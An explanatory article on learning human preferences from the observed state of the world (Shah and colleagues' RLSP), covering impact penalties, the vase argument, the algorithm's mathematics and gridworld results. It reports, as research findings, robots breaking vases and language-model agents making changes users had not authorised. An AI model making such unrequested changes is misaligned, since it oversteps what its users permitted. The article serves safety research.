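# The unbroken vase: inferring human preferences from the state of the world

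## What does an unbroken vase tell a robot about what people want?

Learning preferences from the state of the world is an artificial intelligence technique for inferring what people want from how they have left their surroundings. Other techniques for learning preferences need a person to demonstrate the task, choose between two outcomes, or give a rating. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued that a robot in a home or an office has evidence of what people want before anyone gives it feedback, because the people there have already been arranging the place to suit themselves.

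In the researchers' example, Alice asks a household robot to go to the purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, but Alice forgets to mention it, so her instruction gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking it. Yet the vase is intact, even though Alice had been moving around the room for some time before the robot arrived. The researchers argued that the robot can infer from this that she probably cares about the vase, and that it should take the longer way round.

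### Rewards and side effects

The example assumes a robot that uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns to act in ways that earn the highest possible score. A reward function assigns that score to states of the world. Suppose the designer turns Alice's request into a reward only for standing at the purple door. The robot then compares routes only by how long they take, and it goes through the vase. Better foresight would not help. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that the robot already predicts the breakage perfectly well. The prediction doesn't change what the robot does, because broken vases don't affect its score.

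The same two researchers asked readers to find the flaws in a reward that gives a robot waiter one point per dish served and favors quick service. Their own list, which they called incomplete, included tracking oil across the furniture, knocking over a cabinet of wine bottles, and continuing to serve during a power cut. People don't mention clean furniture, intact bottles or a working power supply in their instructions because they are so used to having them.

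In this literature, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the vase the standard example. It describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the paper points out that the robot could disrupt many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that nobody can list every disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others.

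*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post announcing that paper on Google's research blog, gave a cleaning robot and a vase as its first example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments built on small grids of squares, also included a vase. In 2018 Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, quoted the box-and-vase passage at the start of *Worrying about the Vase*, which proposed a remedy. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases in his 100 randomly generated grids.

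The problem persists beyond toy settings. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and elsewhere gave 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks to eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the successful ones, they also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. To score the runs, the researchers had to write down which changes the user permitted in each task. They could do this because they had made the 201 tasks themselves, but a designer can't do it for an agent released into somebody's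 house.

### Impact penalties

Before 2019 the usual remedy was an impact penalty, a term in the reward that punishes an agent for changing its surroundings, whether or not people would mind the change. It spares the designer the list of vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, broke such penalties down into two choices: a baseline state with which to compare the world, and a measure *d* of how far the world has deviated from it. At each step the agent then receives

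$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* is the baseline state, and β sets how heavily deviation counts.

The agent's starting state is a poor baseline, though the obvious one. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that an agent held to it would resist all change, including changes made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

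The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for the meal. But this baseline gives an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt a reason to put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive.

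Relative reachability is a way of measuring deviation. It takes every possible state of the world, compares how easily the agent can get there from the present state and from the baseline, and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here *R(x; y)* is the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact permanently unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

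Attainable utility preservation puts goals in the place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions *R₁, R₂, …* and charged it for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue them compared with doing nothing (∅):

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

*Q* stands for the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action. The auxiliary functions do not have to resemble anything people care about. In the gridworld tests, as few as five random functions were enough, apparently because an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many.

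Neither measure contains information about which changes people would welcome. Shah and Krasheninnikov objected to impact measures for this reason. In their example, a robot that is asked for coffee and penalized for impact might go out and buy it, because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker.

Krakovna and colleagues addressed a similar case. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but if β is moderate, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. This doesn't solve the coffee example, where the robot has two ways to earn its reward. The penalty alone makes it choose the one that leaves the kitchen untouched, though Alice may be happy for somebody to use her coffee maker. Lowering β until the robot will brew coffee also lowers the penalty for breaking things. To tell changes Alice accepts from changes she doesn't, the robot needs some evidence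 about what she wants.

### The argument from the vase

Shah and colleagues proposed to take that evidence from the room. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Alice acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived, and she acted on her preferences.
2. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it.
3. If she had not cared either way, she would probably have broken it at some point, since relatively few ways of going about her business in that room spare the vase.
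4. The vase is whole.
5. So she probably wanted it whole.

This argument by elimination also works for things other than vases. Shah and Krasheninnikov applied it to a clean floor. People who wanted dirt would have brought some in, and people who did not care would eventually have walked across in dirty shoes, so the people there probably want the floor clean.

If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would probably have broken it already, since that takes only a moment. Whether an indifferent Alice would have broken it by accident depends on how many opportunities she had. Suppose, for illustration, that an indifferent Alice breaks the vase on one in twenty crossings of the room, that an Alice who cares about it never does, and that the robot initially considers the two equally likely. After ten crossings, an indifferent Alice would still have an intact vase about 60% of the time, so the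 robot should put the probability that she is indifferent at 37%. After sixty crossings, her vase would have survived less than 5% of the time, and the probability falls to about 4%. If she never crossed that part of the room, the probability stays at one half however many years pass. Shah and colleagues noted that the longer the vase has stood unbroken, the more reason there is to suspect that Alice cared about it, but this holds only if the extra time gave her more chances to break it.

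Shah and Krasheninnikov called Alice's caring "the only consistent explanation", which is a little too strong, because an indifferent Alice could leave the vase unbroken by luck. The algorithm they built on the argument, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), therefore uses probabilities.

The robot can use the same reasoning to work out what it may ignore. The room in the example also has carpets, but it would look the same whatever Alice thinks about walking on them, so its state reveals almost nothing about that preference. Shah and Krasheninnikov state the general rule in terms of effort. A vase in a busy room stays intact only if somebody takes care not to break it, so its survival is evidence of what that person values. Dust on the vase reveals little about preferences, because it would gather under almost any set of them.

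### Why doing nothing is usually safe

Most people would accept that a robot in doubt should leave things alone. If Alice has already arranged the room to her liking, most changes will make it worse, so doing nothing will often be among the better options. Amodei and colleagues made nearly the same point in 2016 to explain why side effects tend to be bad: they disturb a status quo that "may reflect human preferences". Shah and colleagues reversed the reasoning and treated the status quo as data about those preferences.

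On this view, the inaction baseline is appealing because Alice has already worked on the room. Turner and colleagues made a related observation about their own method, that every choice of baseline assumes something about how the environment came to be set up in a way that favours the correct objective. An impact penalty applies its assumption to the whole room, so it protects the carpet as strongly as the vase. Under the 2019 proposal, the robot instead estimates how much effort each feature of the room took. To do this it needs a theory of how Alice behaves, which an impact penalty does not require.

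The request itself limits the presumption in favour of inaction. People ask for chores because they want something in the house to change, so in that one respect the present state is not what Alice wants.

### A basket of apples

The state a robot observes can also suggest what it should do. Shah and colleagues imagined a robot that finds a basket full of apples near an apple tree. The apples would not be in the basket unless Alice had picked them, so the robot can reasonably infer that she wants apples harvested.

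The vase was likely to be broken but wasn't, and from this the robot learns a restriction on how it carries out other tasks. The robot learns a task from the apples, where something unlikely did happen. Shah and colleagues thought the observed state was particularly useful for inferring restrictions, which people forget to spell out. They were less sure about inferring tasks, since a robot that has inferred a task for itself may do it instead of the one Alice set.

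Both inferences require the robot to know the dynamics, the rules by which actions and natural processes change the state. A robot that thought apples rolled into baskets on their own would learn nothing about Alice from a full basket. The importance of the dynamics was not clear at first. Shah has recalled that the project's original example had several intact vases, because he then believed that repetition mattered. One vase turned out to be enough for a robot that knows the dynamics, since it can work out that broken vases stay broken and that Alice must have avoided this one. A robot without that knowledge could still look for patterns and protect them, but it could protect the wrong ones. For example, most cliffs have no warning sign beside them, and a robot protecting that pattern would stop people from putting signs up.

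The work first appeared as *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State* at a 2018 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Shah and colleagues presented the full paper under its present title as a poster at ICLR, another such conference, in 2019. In February 2019, Shah explained it to a wider audience in two blog posts, according to *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The same insight later became the thesis of Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

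### How people read physical traces

People make inferences of this sort without training, and psychologists have measured how well. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 American adults 23 pictures of a room. Each picture was a seven-by-seven grid with up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners, and a small pile of cookie crumbs dropped by someone who had walked through. Participants used sliders to judge which corner the person had been heading for and, if there was more than one door, which one the person had come in by.

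The researchers compared these judgments with a model that weights every path the person might have taken by how well it serves a given goal and how likely it is to leave crumbs on that square. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at *r* = 0.94. The correlation was 0.49 for a statistical model that used only surface cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner. In a second experiment, another 40 adults drew the path they thought the person had taken, and the drawings largely matched the model's reconstructions. A third group saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The model matched their judgments less closely, at 0.76.

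These results support the idea that people reason from traces by reconstructing what happened, as the 2019 argument requires a robot to do. They are more relevant to the apples example than to the vase example. The participants reasoned from crumbs that a person had left behind, and they knew that everyone walked straight to one of three corners. They did not have to infer a preference from the absence of damage, as the robot does with the vase.

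Research on children is somewhat closer to the robot's problem. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner's (2024) review describes studies in which young children looked at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and others shut, and inferred whether someone had been searching and how well that person knew where to look. In other studies, people who saw an orderly arrangement tended to think someone had made it, but this tendency weakened or even reversed when gravity could have produced the order. A robot that knows the dynamics of its environment likewise discounts order as evidence of human action when it could have arisen without anyone acting.

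Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, in *What happened here?*, studied how children use physical reasoning to infer actions from indirect evidence. By preschool age, children can tell which actions are likely to leave a trace. For example, lifting an upturned cup full of rice will probably scatter some grains, while lifting one that covers a few large rocks may leave no sign. The vase argument needs the same knowledge, since an intact vase is evidence about Alice only because the room would still show the damage if she had broken it.

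## How can a reward function be inferred from a single state?

Shah and colleagues treated the robot's problem as an extreme case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. IRL usually has plenty of behaviour to work from. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. The robot in Alice's room sees only the observed state, *s₀*, which is the state of the room after her last action, and has not watched her do anything.

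### The brute-force version

Shah and Krasheninnikov began with a method that should work but is impossible to run in practice. The robot lists every reward function Alice might have. For each one, it simulates what she would have done over the *T* steps before the robot arrived, and compares the room at the end of the simulation with the room it sees. It keeps only the reward functions that lead to the observed state.

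Most of the functions left on the list will assign higher reward to intact vases. They will vary in how they score dust, because it gathers regardless of what Alice wants.

The robot could also start from the past. It would list every trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that could have ended in *s₀*, use IRL to find the reward that best explains each one, and pool the results. With five actions available at each step, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions over 20 steps, so this version is impractical too. RLSP is based on the same idea but gets the pooled answer without listing the trajectories.

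### A model of Alice

To simulate Alice, the robot needs a description of her situation. Reinforcement learning researchers use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a horizon *T*. The dynamics are the probabilities *P(s′ | s, a)* that the room changes from state *s* to state *s′* when Alice takes action *a*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In RLSP, the robot knows every part of this process except the reward function.

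The reward function has a simple form:

$$r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Here *f(s)* is a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The designer chooses the features, and the robot has to find the weights θ. If broken vases have a weight of −1, Alice loses one point at every step for each broken vase.

Without this restriction, any function of the state could be the reward, and the robot could choose one that gives a point for *s₀* and nothing for any other state. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, warned of this degenerate answer, which explains the observed state without revealing what Alice liked about it.

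The robot also has to predict how Alice acts on her reward. If it assumed that she never made mistakes, a single mistake could lead it to rule out her true preferences. RLSP therefore treats her as Boltzmann-rational, which means that her probability of taking an action grows exponentially with its *Q*, the total reward she can expect after taking it. If one action's *Q* is 1 higher than another's, she is about 2.7 times as likely to take it, and if it is 5 higher, about 148 times, so she makes large mistakes much less often than small ones.

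The soft Bellman equations give the *Q* values. The robot solves them backwards, starting from the moment it arrived:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

The first line gives *Q*, the reward for the present state plus the value of whatever state comes next. The second line gives the value of a state, *V*, and the third gives π, the probability that Alice takes each action. An ordinary Bellman equation sets *V* to the *Q* of the best action. The "soft" version lets every action contribute, the good ones much more than the bad ones.

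There are several ways to justify this model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the same exponential rule for someone who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Rawat and Rust showed that economists reach the same formulas by assuming that people always take the best action but have passing reasons that an observer can't see. Under that assumption, if Alice steps on a vase she likes, she may have been in a hurry rather than careless, but the robot's calculation is the same either way.

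RLSP takes its model of Alice's behavior from maximum causal entropy IRL, which uses a principle Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Entropy measures how unpredictable Alice's choices are. The method assumes she behaves in the least predictable way that would produce the same features on average, so that it attributes no more purpose to her than the evidence requires.

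"Causal" means that each of Alice's choices depends only on what she could have known when she made it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example of what can go wrong without this condition. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that half the time leads to a state worth −100. A simpler formula that omits the causal condition can predict that the agent will take the shortcut, because it in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome for a small penalty. A robot that used this formula in a room where chance plays a part could conclude that Alice intended something that happened by luck.

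### From a trajectory to a state

Once the robot has π, it can work out how probable any trajectory is for a given θ. Ordinary IRL looks for the θ that makes the observed trajectories most probable. Since the robot has observed only the end of one, Shah and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

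This is the likelihood of θ. Each term is the probability of one possible past, a trajectory τ that ends in *s₀*. It is the probability that Alice started in state *s₋T*, multiplied at every step by the probability of her action and the probability of the room's next state. Only the action probabilities, given by π, depend on her preferences. The robot may know *s₋T* or have only a probability distribution over it.

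### A vase and three steps

A small example shows how the likelihood behaves and can be worked by hand. It was invented for this explanation and does not come from the 2019 tests. A vase starts whole and, once broken, stays broken. Alice acts for three steps. While the vase is whole, she can cut through and break it or walk round it. Once it is broken, she still has two actions, but neither mends it. Each step spent in the broken state adds *w* to her reward, so a negative *w* means she wants the vase whole.

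Nothing in this room happens by chance, and in that case the soft Bellman equations reduce to a simple rule: the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Alice has eight possible sequences of actions. In one, she walks round every time and the vase survives. In another she breaks it at the last step, in two she breaks it at the second step, and in four at the first. The probability that the robot finds the vase whole is therefore

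$$p(\text{whole} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w} + 2e^{2w} + 4e^{3w}}$$

If Alice is indifferent (*w* = 0), all eight sequences are equally likely and the answer is one in eight. If *w* = −1, it is about 0.54. Suppose the robot considers three values of *w* and initially thinks them equally likely. Seeing the vase whole changes its beliefs as follows:

| Alice's reward per broken step (*w*) | Chance the vase is whole after 3 steps | Robot's belief after seeing it whole | Chance the vase is whole after 10 steps |
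|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wants it whole) | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| +1 (wants it broken) | 0.010 | 0.015 | below 0.000001 |

After three steps, there is still nearly a one in five chance that Alice is indifferent. After ten steps, an indifferent Alice would almost certainly have broken the vase, while one with *w* = −1 would have kept it whole 43% of the time. If the robot started again with both possibilities equally likely and saw a whole vase after ten steps, it would be more than 99% sure that *w* was −1.

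The chance for *w* = −1 barely falls, because Alice is more careful when more time remains. Over three steps, her probability of walking round the vase is 0.89, then 0.83, then 0.73. Breaking it at the first step loses her three points, while breaking it at the last step loses her only one, because the model stops counting her reward when the robot arrives.

Jeon and colleagues instead treated the observed state as something Alice implicitly chose from all possible states, and scored each state by the average reward of the trajectories that lead to it. This lets the same formula cover observed states, demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off. But the formula ignores the number of ways to break the vase, so an indifferent Alice has an even chance of leaving it whole, whether after three steps or ten. RLSP counts those ways, so an intact vase is stronger evidence against indifference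 the longer Alice has been acting.

### Finding the best weights

A real room has more than one weight to find, and the robot can't test every combination. RLSP instead starts with a guess at θ and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction raises the logarithm of the likelihood fastest. That direction is the gradient, and Shah and colleagues showed that it is a weighted average:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

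The sum is over the same trajectories as before. For each trajectory, the robot takes the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if Alice had demonstrated it, and weights that gradient by the trajectory's probability given the observed state and the current guess at the reward function. This is the same pooling as in the brute-force version, but with exact weights.

When nothing happens by chance, the gradient for a single trajectory is a subtraction:

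$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) \;-\; \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$$

The first term counts the features along the trajectory. The second, 𝓕, is the expected count for an Alice who starts in the same place and acts on the current θ. If the trajectory contains less of some feature than expected, the weight on that feature goes down. In a room with random events, another term corrects for Alice not knowing which outcome her action would have.

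Lindner and colleagues explained the gradient as a comparison between a backward simulation and a forward one. Suppose the robot currently guesses that Alice wants the vase broken. In every past that leads to *s₀*, the vase is whole, but when the robot simulates Alice forwards from the start of such a past, she breaks it. This mismatch lowers the reward for broken vases.

In the three-step example, the vase is never broken in the only past that fits the observed state. An indifferent Alice would spend 2.1 steps with a broken vase on average, so at *w* = 0 the gradient is −2.1 and the robot lowers its estimate of *w*. At *w* = −1 she would still spend 0.82 steps with a broken vase on average, so the robot lowers its estimate further.

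The robot can compute all this without listing trajectories, by dynamic programming, which means solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Two trajectories that meet in the same state at the same time have the same possible futures from then on, so the robot can combine them there. It makes two passes:

1. Going backwards from its arrival to Alice's first step, it solves the soft Bellman equations and works out the expected feature counts 𝓕 for every state.
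2. Going forwards again, it works out *pₜ(s)*, the probability that Alice was in each state *s* at each step *t*, together with a running total *Gₜ(s)* of the gradients of all the pasts that lead there, each multiplied by its probability.

The running total follows the rule

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} \big(G_t(s) + p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a)\big)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

where *gₜ* is the contribution of a single step. At the end, the gradient is *G₀(s₀)* divided by *p₀(s₀)*. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially, but the robot still has to store values for every possible state. That is feasible for a room drawn on a small grid. For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with learned simulations.

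### Why the estimate needs a prior

In the vase example, the gradient never reaches zero. The chance of a whole vase is 0.54 at *w* = −1, 0.95 at *w* = −3 and 0.993 at *w* = −5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as *w* falls. No value of *w* maximizes the likelihood, so a robot that relied on the likelihood alone would conclude that Alice's dislike of broken vases was infinite.

A prior prevents this. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that makes large weights improbable before the robot has seen anything. If it is centred on zero with standard deviation σ, it adds −θ/σ² to the gradient. This term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly for weights of larger magnitude, and the estimate settles where the pull balances the evidence. In the vase example, that happens at about *w* = −0.92 when σ is 1 and −1.54 when σ is 2. The size of the inferred weight therefore depends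 heavily on the designer's choice of σ, although the evidence determines its sign.

Another reason the size of the weights is ambiguous is that larger weights also make Alice less prone to error in RLSP. Doubling every weight doubles the difference in value between a good action and a bad one, so she chooses the bad one less often. An unbroken vase could mean that she cares a great deal about it or that she is rarely clumsy, and the model has no separate parameter for clumsiness.

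Watching Alice for longer would not remove all such doubts. Rawat and Rust discuss the well-known result that even an observer who knows exactly how likely a person is to take each action in each state can't recover a unique reward function without further assumptions. Some of the possible reward functions produce the same behaviour in the current environment but different behaviour when the dynamics change. RLSP rules out many of these by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of chosen features, so the quality of its answer depends on which features are chosen.

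The robot could keep a range of plausible rewards instead of settling on one estimate. Shah and colleagues wrote a version that draws many samples of θ in proportion to their probability given *s₀*. It was slower and noisier in early trials, and they did not test it further. In those trials, they still averaged the samples into a single reward. They thought the full range could still be useful, for example to help the robot decide which preferences to ask Alice about.

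### Combining the inferred reward with the request

The inferred reward is a poor guide on its own. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing this reward when she arrived at *s₀*, so *s₀* usually scores about as high as any state can. A robot that followed only the inferred reward would therefore often do nothing. The specified reward, which the designer wrote down, usually favors changing the state. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to tidy it, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy and may give it a reason to leave the mess alone.

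Shah and colleagues simply added the two:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

The number λ sets how much the request counts. Suppose the robot has inferred a reward of −0.92 for each step with a broken vase, and the request gives it 1 point for each step at the purple door. If going through the vase gets it there two steps sooner but leaves the vase broken for ten steps, the shortcut gains 2λ points and loses 9.2. The robot walks round the vase if λ is below 4.6. With the wider prior, which gave −1.54, the limit would be 7.7. Widening the prior has much the same effect as lowering λ, and the designer can't determine the right value from the room or the request. In the 2019 tests, the researchers tuned λ.

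Shah and colleagues also tried putting the request into the prior. They centred the bell curve on the specified reward instead of zero, and used the reward RLSP inferred as the final reward. They pointed out that the conflict remains, even though this looks like the proper Bayesian approach. Under the new prior, Alice's own reward probably resembles the one she gave the robot. But the two should differ predictably, because she has already arranged the room to suit her and is now asking for a change. Yet if the prior gave the specified reward little weight, the robot would have no reason to do the job.

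The researchers compared the two methods by varying the width of the prior in three of their test environments and measuring how much of the true reward the robot obtained. They repeated the comparison with some randomness in the robot's choices, because a robot that always takes the best action changes its behaviour abruptly, which hides small differences. The methods performed similarly, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

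Krasheninnikov and Shah returned to the problem with van Hoof in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021). They argued that when two rewards conflict, at least one probably rests on a bad assumption, so the robot should become less certain instead of compromising between them. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates a robot that follows one reward in some trajectories and the other in the rest. It then uses IRL to find a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of rewards. They proved that a robot planning with any reward in this range, in the same environment and with the same level of noise, does at least as well on the true reward as it would with the worse of the two original rewards.

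They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the robot was supposed to make dough, which both require, and then stop. Of the seven methods tested, MIRD and a variant were the best at keeping the toast reward from overwhelming the cake reward, though the robot occasionally did nothing. Stopping is useful only if someone then tells the robot which dish to make. Shah and Krasheninnikov had already said that, ideally, a robot that notices a conflict would ask Alice.

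Shah and Krasheninnikov also suggested splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing, such as walking to the black door, and what she wanted to keep unchanged along the way, such as the vase. The robot would add only the second part to the request it was given, since it doesn't need to repeat her task. One state from one person doesn't show where to make the split, so they proposed modelling several people who have different tasks but want the same things left alone, or one person whose task changes over time.

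## When does the inference work, and when does it mislead?

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds designed to show its strengths and at least one weakness. For each world they chose a true reward, a specified reward that usually left part of it out, a past state from which Alice started, and the state the robot first observed. The robot then acted to maximize the sum of the inferred and specified rewards. They measured the true reward it earned as a fraction of what the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) would earn. The robot knew the dynamics exactly, and the researchers wrote the features by hand. In the main comparison, the robot also knew Alice's starting state.

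The researchers ran the same worlds with three other policies. The first followed only the specified reward. The second used a deviation penalty, which subtracted reward whenever the features differed from their values in the observed state. The third used relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The researchers tuned the trade-off between the specified reward and the other terms for each method, so the results show every method at a favorable setting.

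| World | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
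| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

### The vase and the train

In the room with the vase, only the robot that followed just the specified reward broke the vase. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases because Alice hadn't walked over this one. The deviation penalty worked because breaking the vase would have changed the number of broken vases, and relative reachability worked because the robot could not have restored the vase after breaking it.

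In this room, RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice slightly liked standing on carpet. Because the robot had her start and end positions, only a few routes were plausible, and most of them happened to cross a carpet. The weight on carpet was too small to do any harm.

The second world adds a toy train that moves along a fixed track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty made the robot break the train immediately, because a moving train keeps changing the feature for its location and a broken one stays put. Krakovna and colleagues had found the same fault with the sushi on the conveyor belt. Relative reachability kept the robot from breaking the train, because the damage is irreversible. RLSP gave a negative weight to broken trains. It gave no weight to the train's location, because no preference about it would have helped explain the observed state. The robots using relative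 reachability and RLSP took the same route over a carpet to the door.

So far, RLSP has had no advantage over relative reachability, which worked without hand-written features. RLSP's advantage appears in the worlds where Alice would welcome a change.

### Apples and batteries

The apple world has three trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer that there is a task to do. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples in the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. Alice's true reward included only the harvest, but the extra weights also favored harvesting, and the robot harvested apples. Neither penalty led the robot to harvest, because a penalty can only subtract reward and the robot had no specified reward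 to gain by acting.

The battery world is a better test of the two approaches. It is the train world without the vases and carpets, and with an unbreakable train that stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started and one when the robot arrived, and nothing replenishes them. The true reward is for a running train and for standing at the purple door. The specified reward is the same as the true one in the easy version, but covers only the door in the hard version.

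Both penalties count using up a battery as a side effect. With either one, the robot solved the easy version only when the penalty was light enough that the reward for a running train outweighed it. It failed the hard version, where the request gave it no reason to touch the battery. RLSP solved both versions. One battery was missing and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. The robot fetched the remaining battery and stood at the purple door except when delivering the battery to the train.

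RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. In this world, wanting the train to run and wanting fewer batteries lead to almost the same behavior, and one observed state can't distinguish them. This was harmless here because the battery belonged in the train anyway. But a robot using the same reward in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries would have a reason to get rid of them.

### The vase Alice never passed

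In the last world, the vase stands far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's way to the purple door. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Under either penalty, the robot avoided the vase, because neither penalty depends on what Alice did.

RLSP had no evidence about this vase, but the robot acted as though Alice were known to be indifferent to it. RLSP's prior is centred on zero, so a feature about which the robot has learned nothing gets a weight of about zero. An impact penalty has the opposite default and protects anything the robot hasn't been told it may change. A robot that kept a range of possible weights could distinguish Alice's indifference from its own lack of evidence. Shah and colleagues suggested using such a range to choose cautious policies, but in the tests RLSP produced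 a single estimate.

The failure disappeared when the researchers repeated the tests without telling the robot the starting state. They used a uniform prior over the past state instead, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely. Alice might then have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there to the black door went through the vase. Since the vase was intact, she might have taken a detour to avoid breaking it. RLSP therefore gave broken vases enough negative weight for the robot to go around the vase.

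Suppose an indifferent Alice breaks the vase on one crossing in twenty, and the robot thinks it equally likely that she crossed that part of the room sixty times or never. She would then leave the vase whole about 52% of the time. If the robot initially gave indifference a probability of one half, it should lower that to about 34% after seeing the vase intact.

The repair works partly by luck, though. Alice actually started in the far corner and never passed the vase. The robot inferred that she cared about the vase from journeys she hadn't made, and it would have inferred the same if she had disliked it. In a home this is often a good kind of error, because an unnecessary detour does much less harm than a broken vase. But the uniform prior doesn't account for that difference, and it only happened to produce the safer mistake here.

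Uncertainty about the start had milder effects in the other worlds:

- In the room with the vase, the weight on broken vases became less negative, because in many of the possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break it. The spurious liking for carpets disappeared.
- In the train world, the weight on broken trains became slightly more negative. The researchers thought this might be because an Alice who started nearer the track would have had more chances to step on the train.
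- In the apple world, the weight on apples in the basket fell, since one or both might have been there before Alice began. The robot still harvested well.
- In the battery world, RLSP picked up a very small liking for a train that was losing charge, because some of the possible pasts had Alice letting it run down. The robot still delivered the battery.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the designer need not be especially careful about this prior.

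### How long Alice had been there

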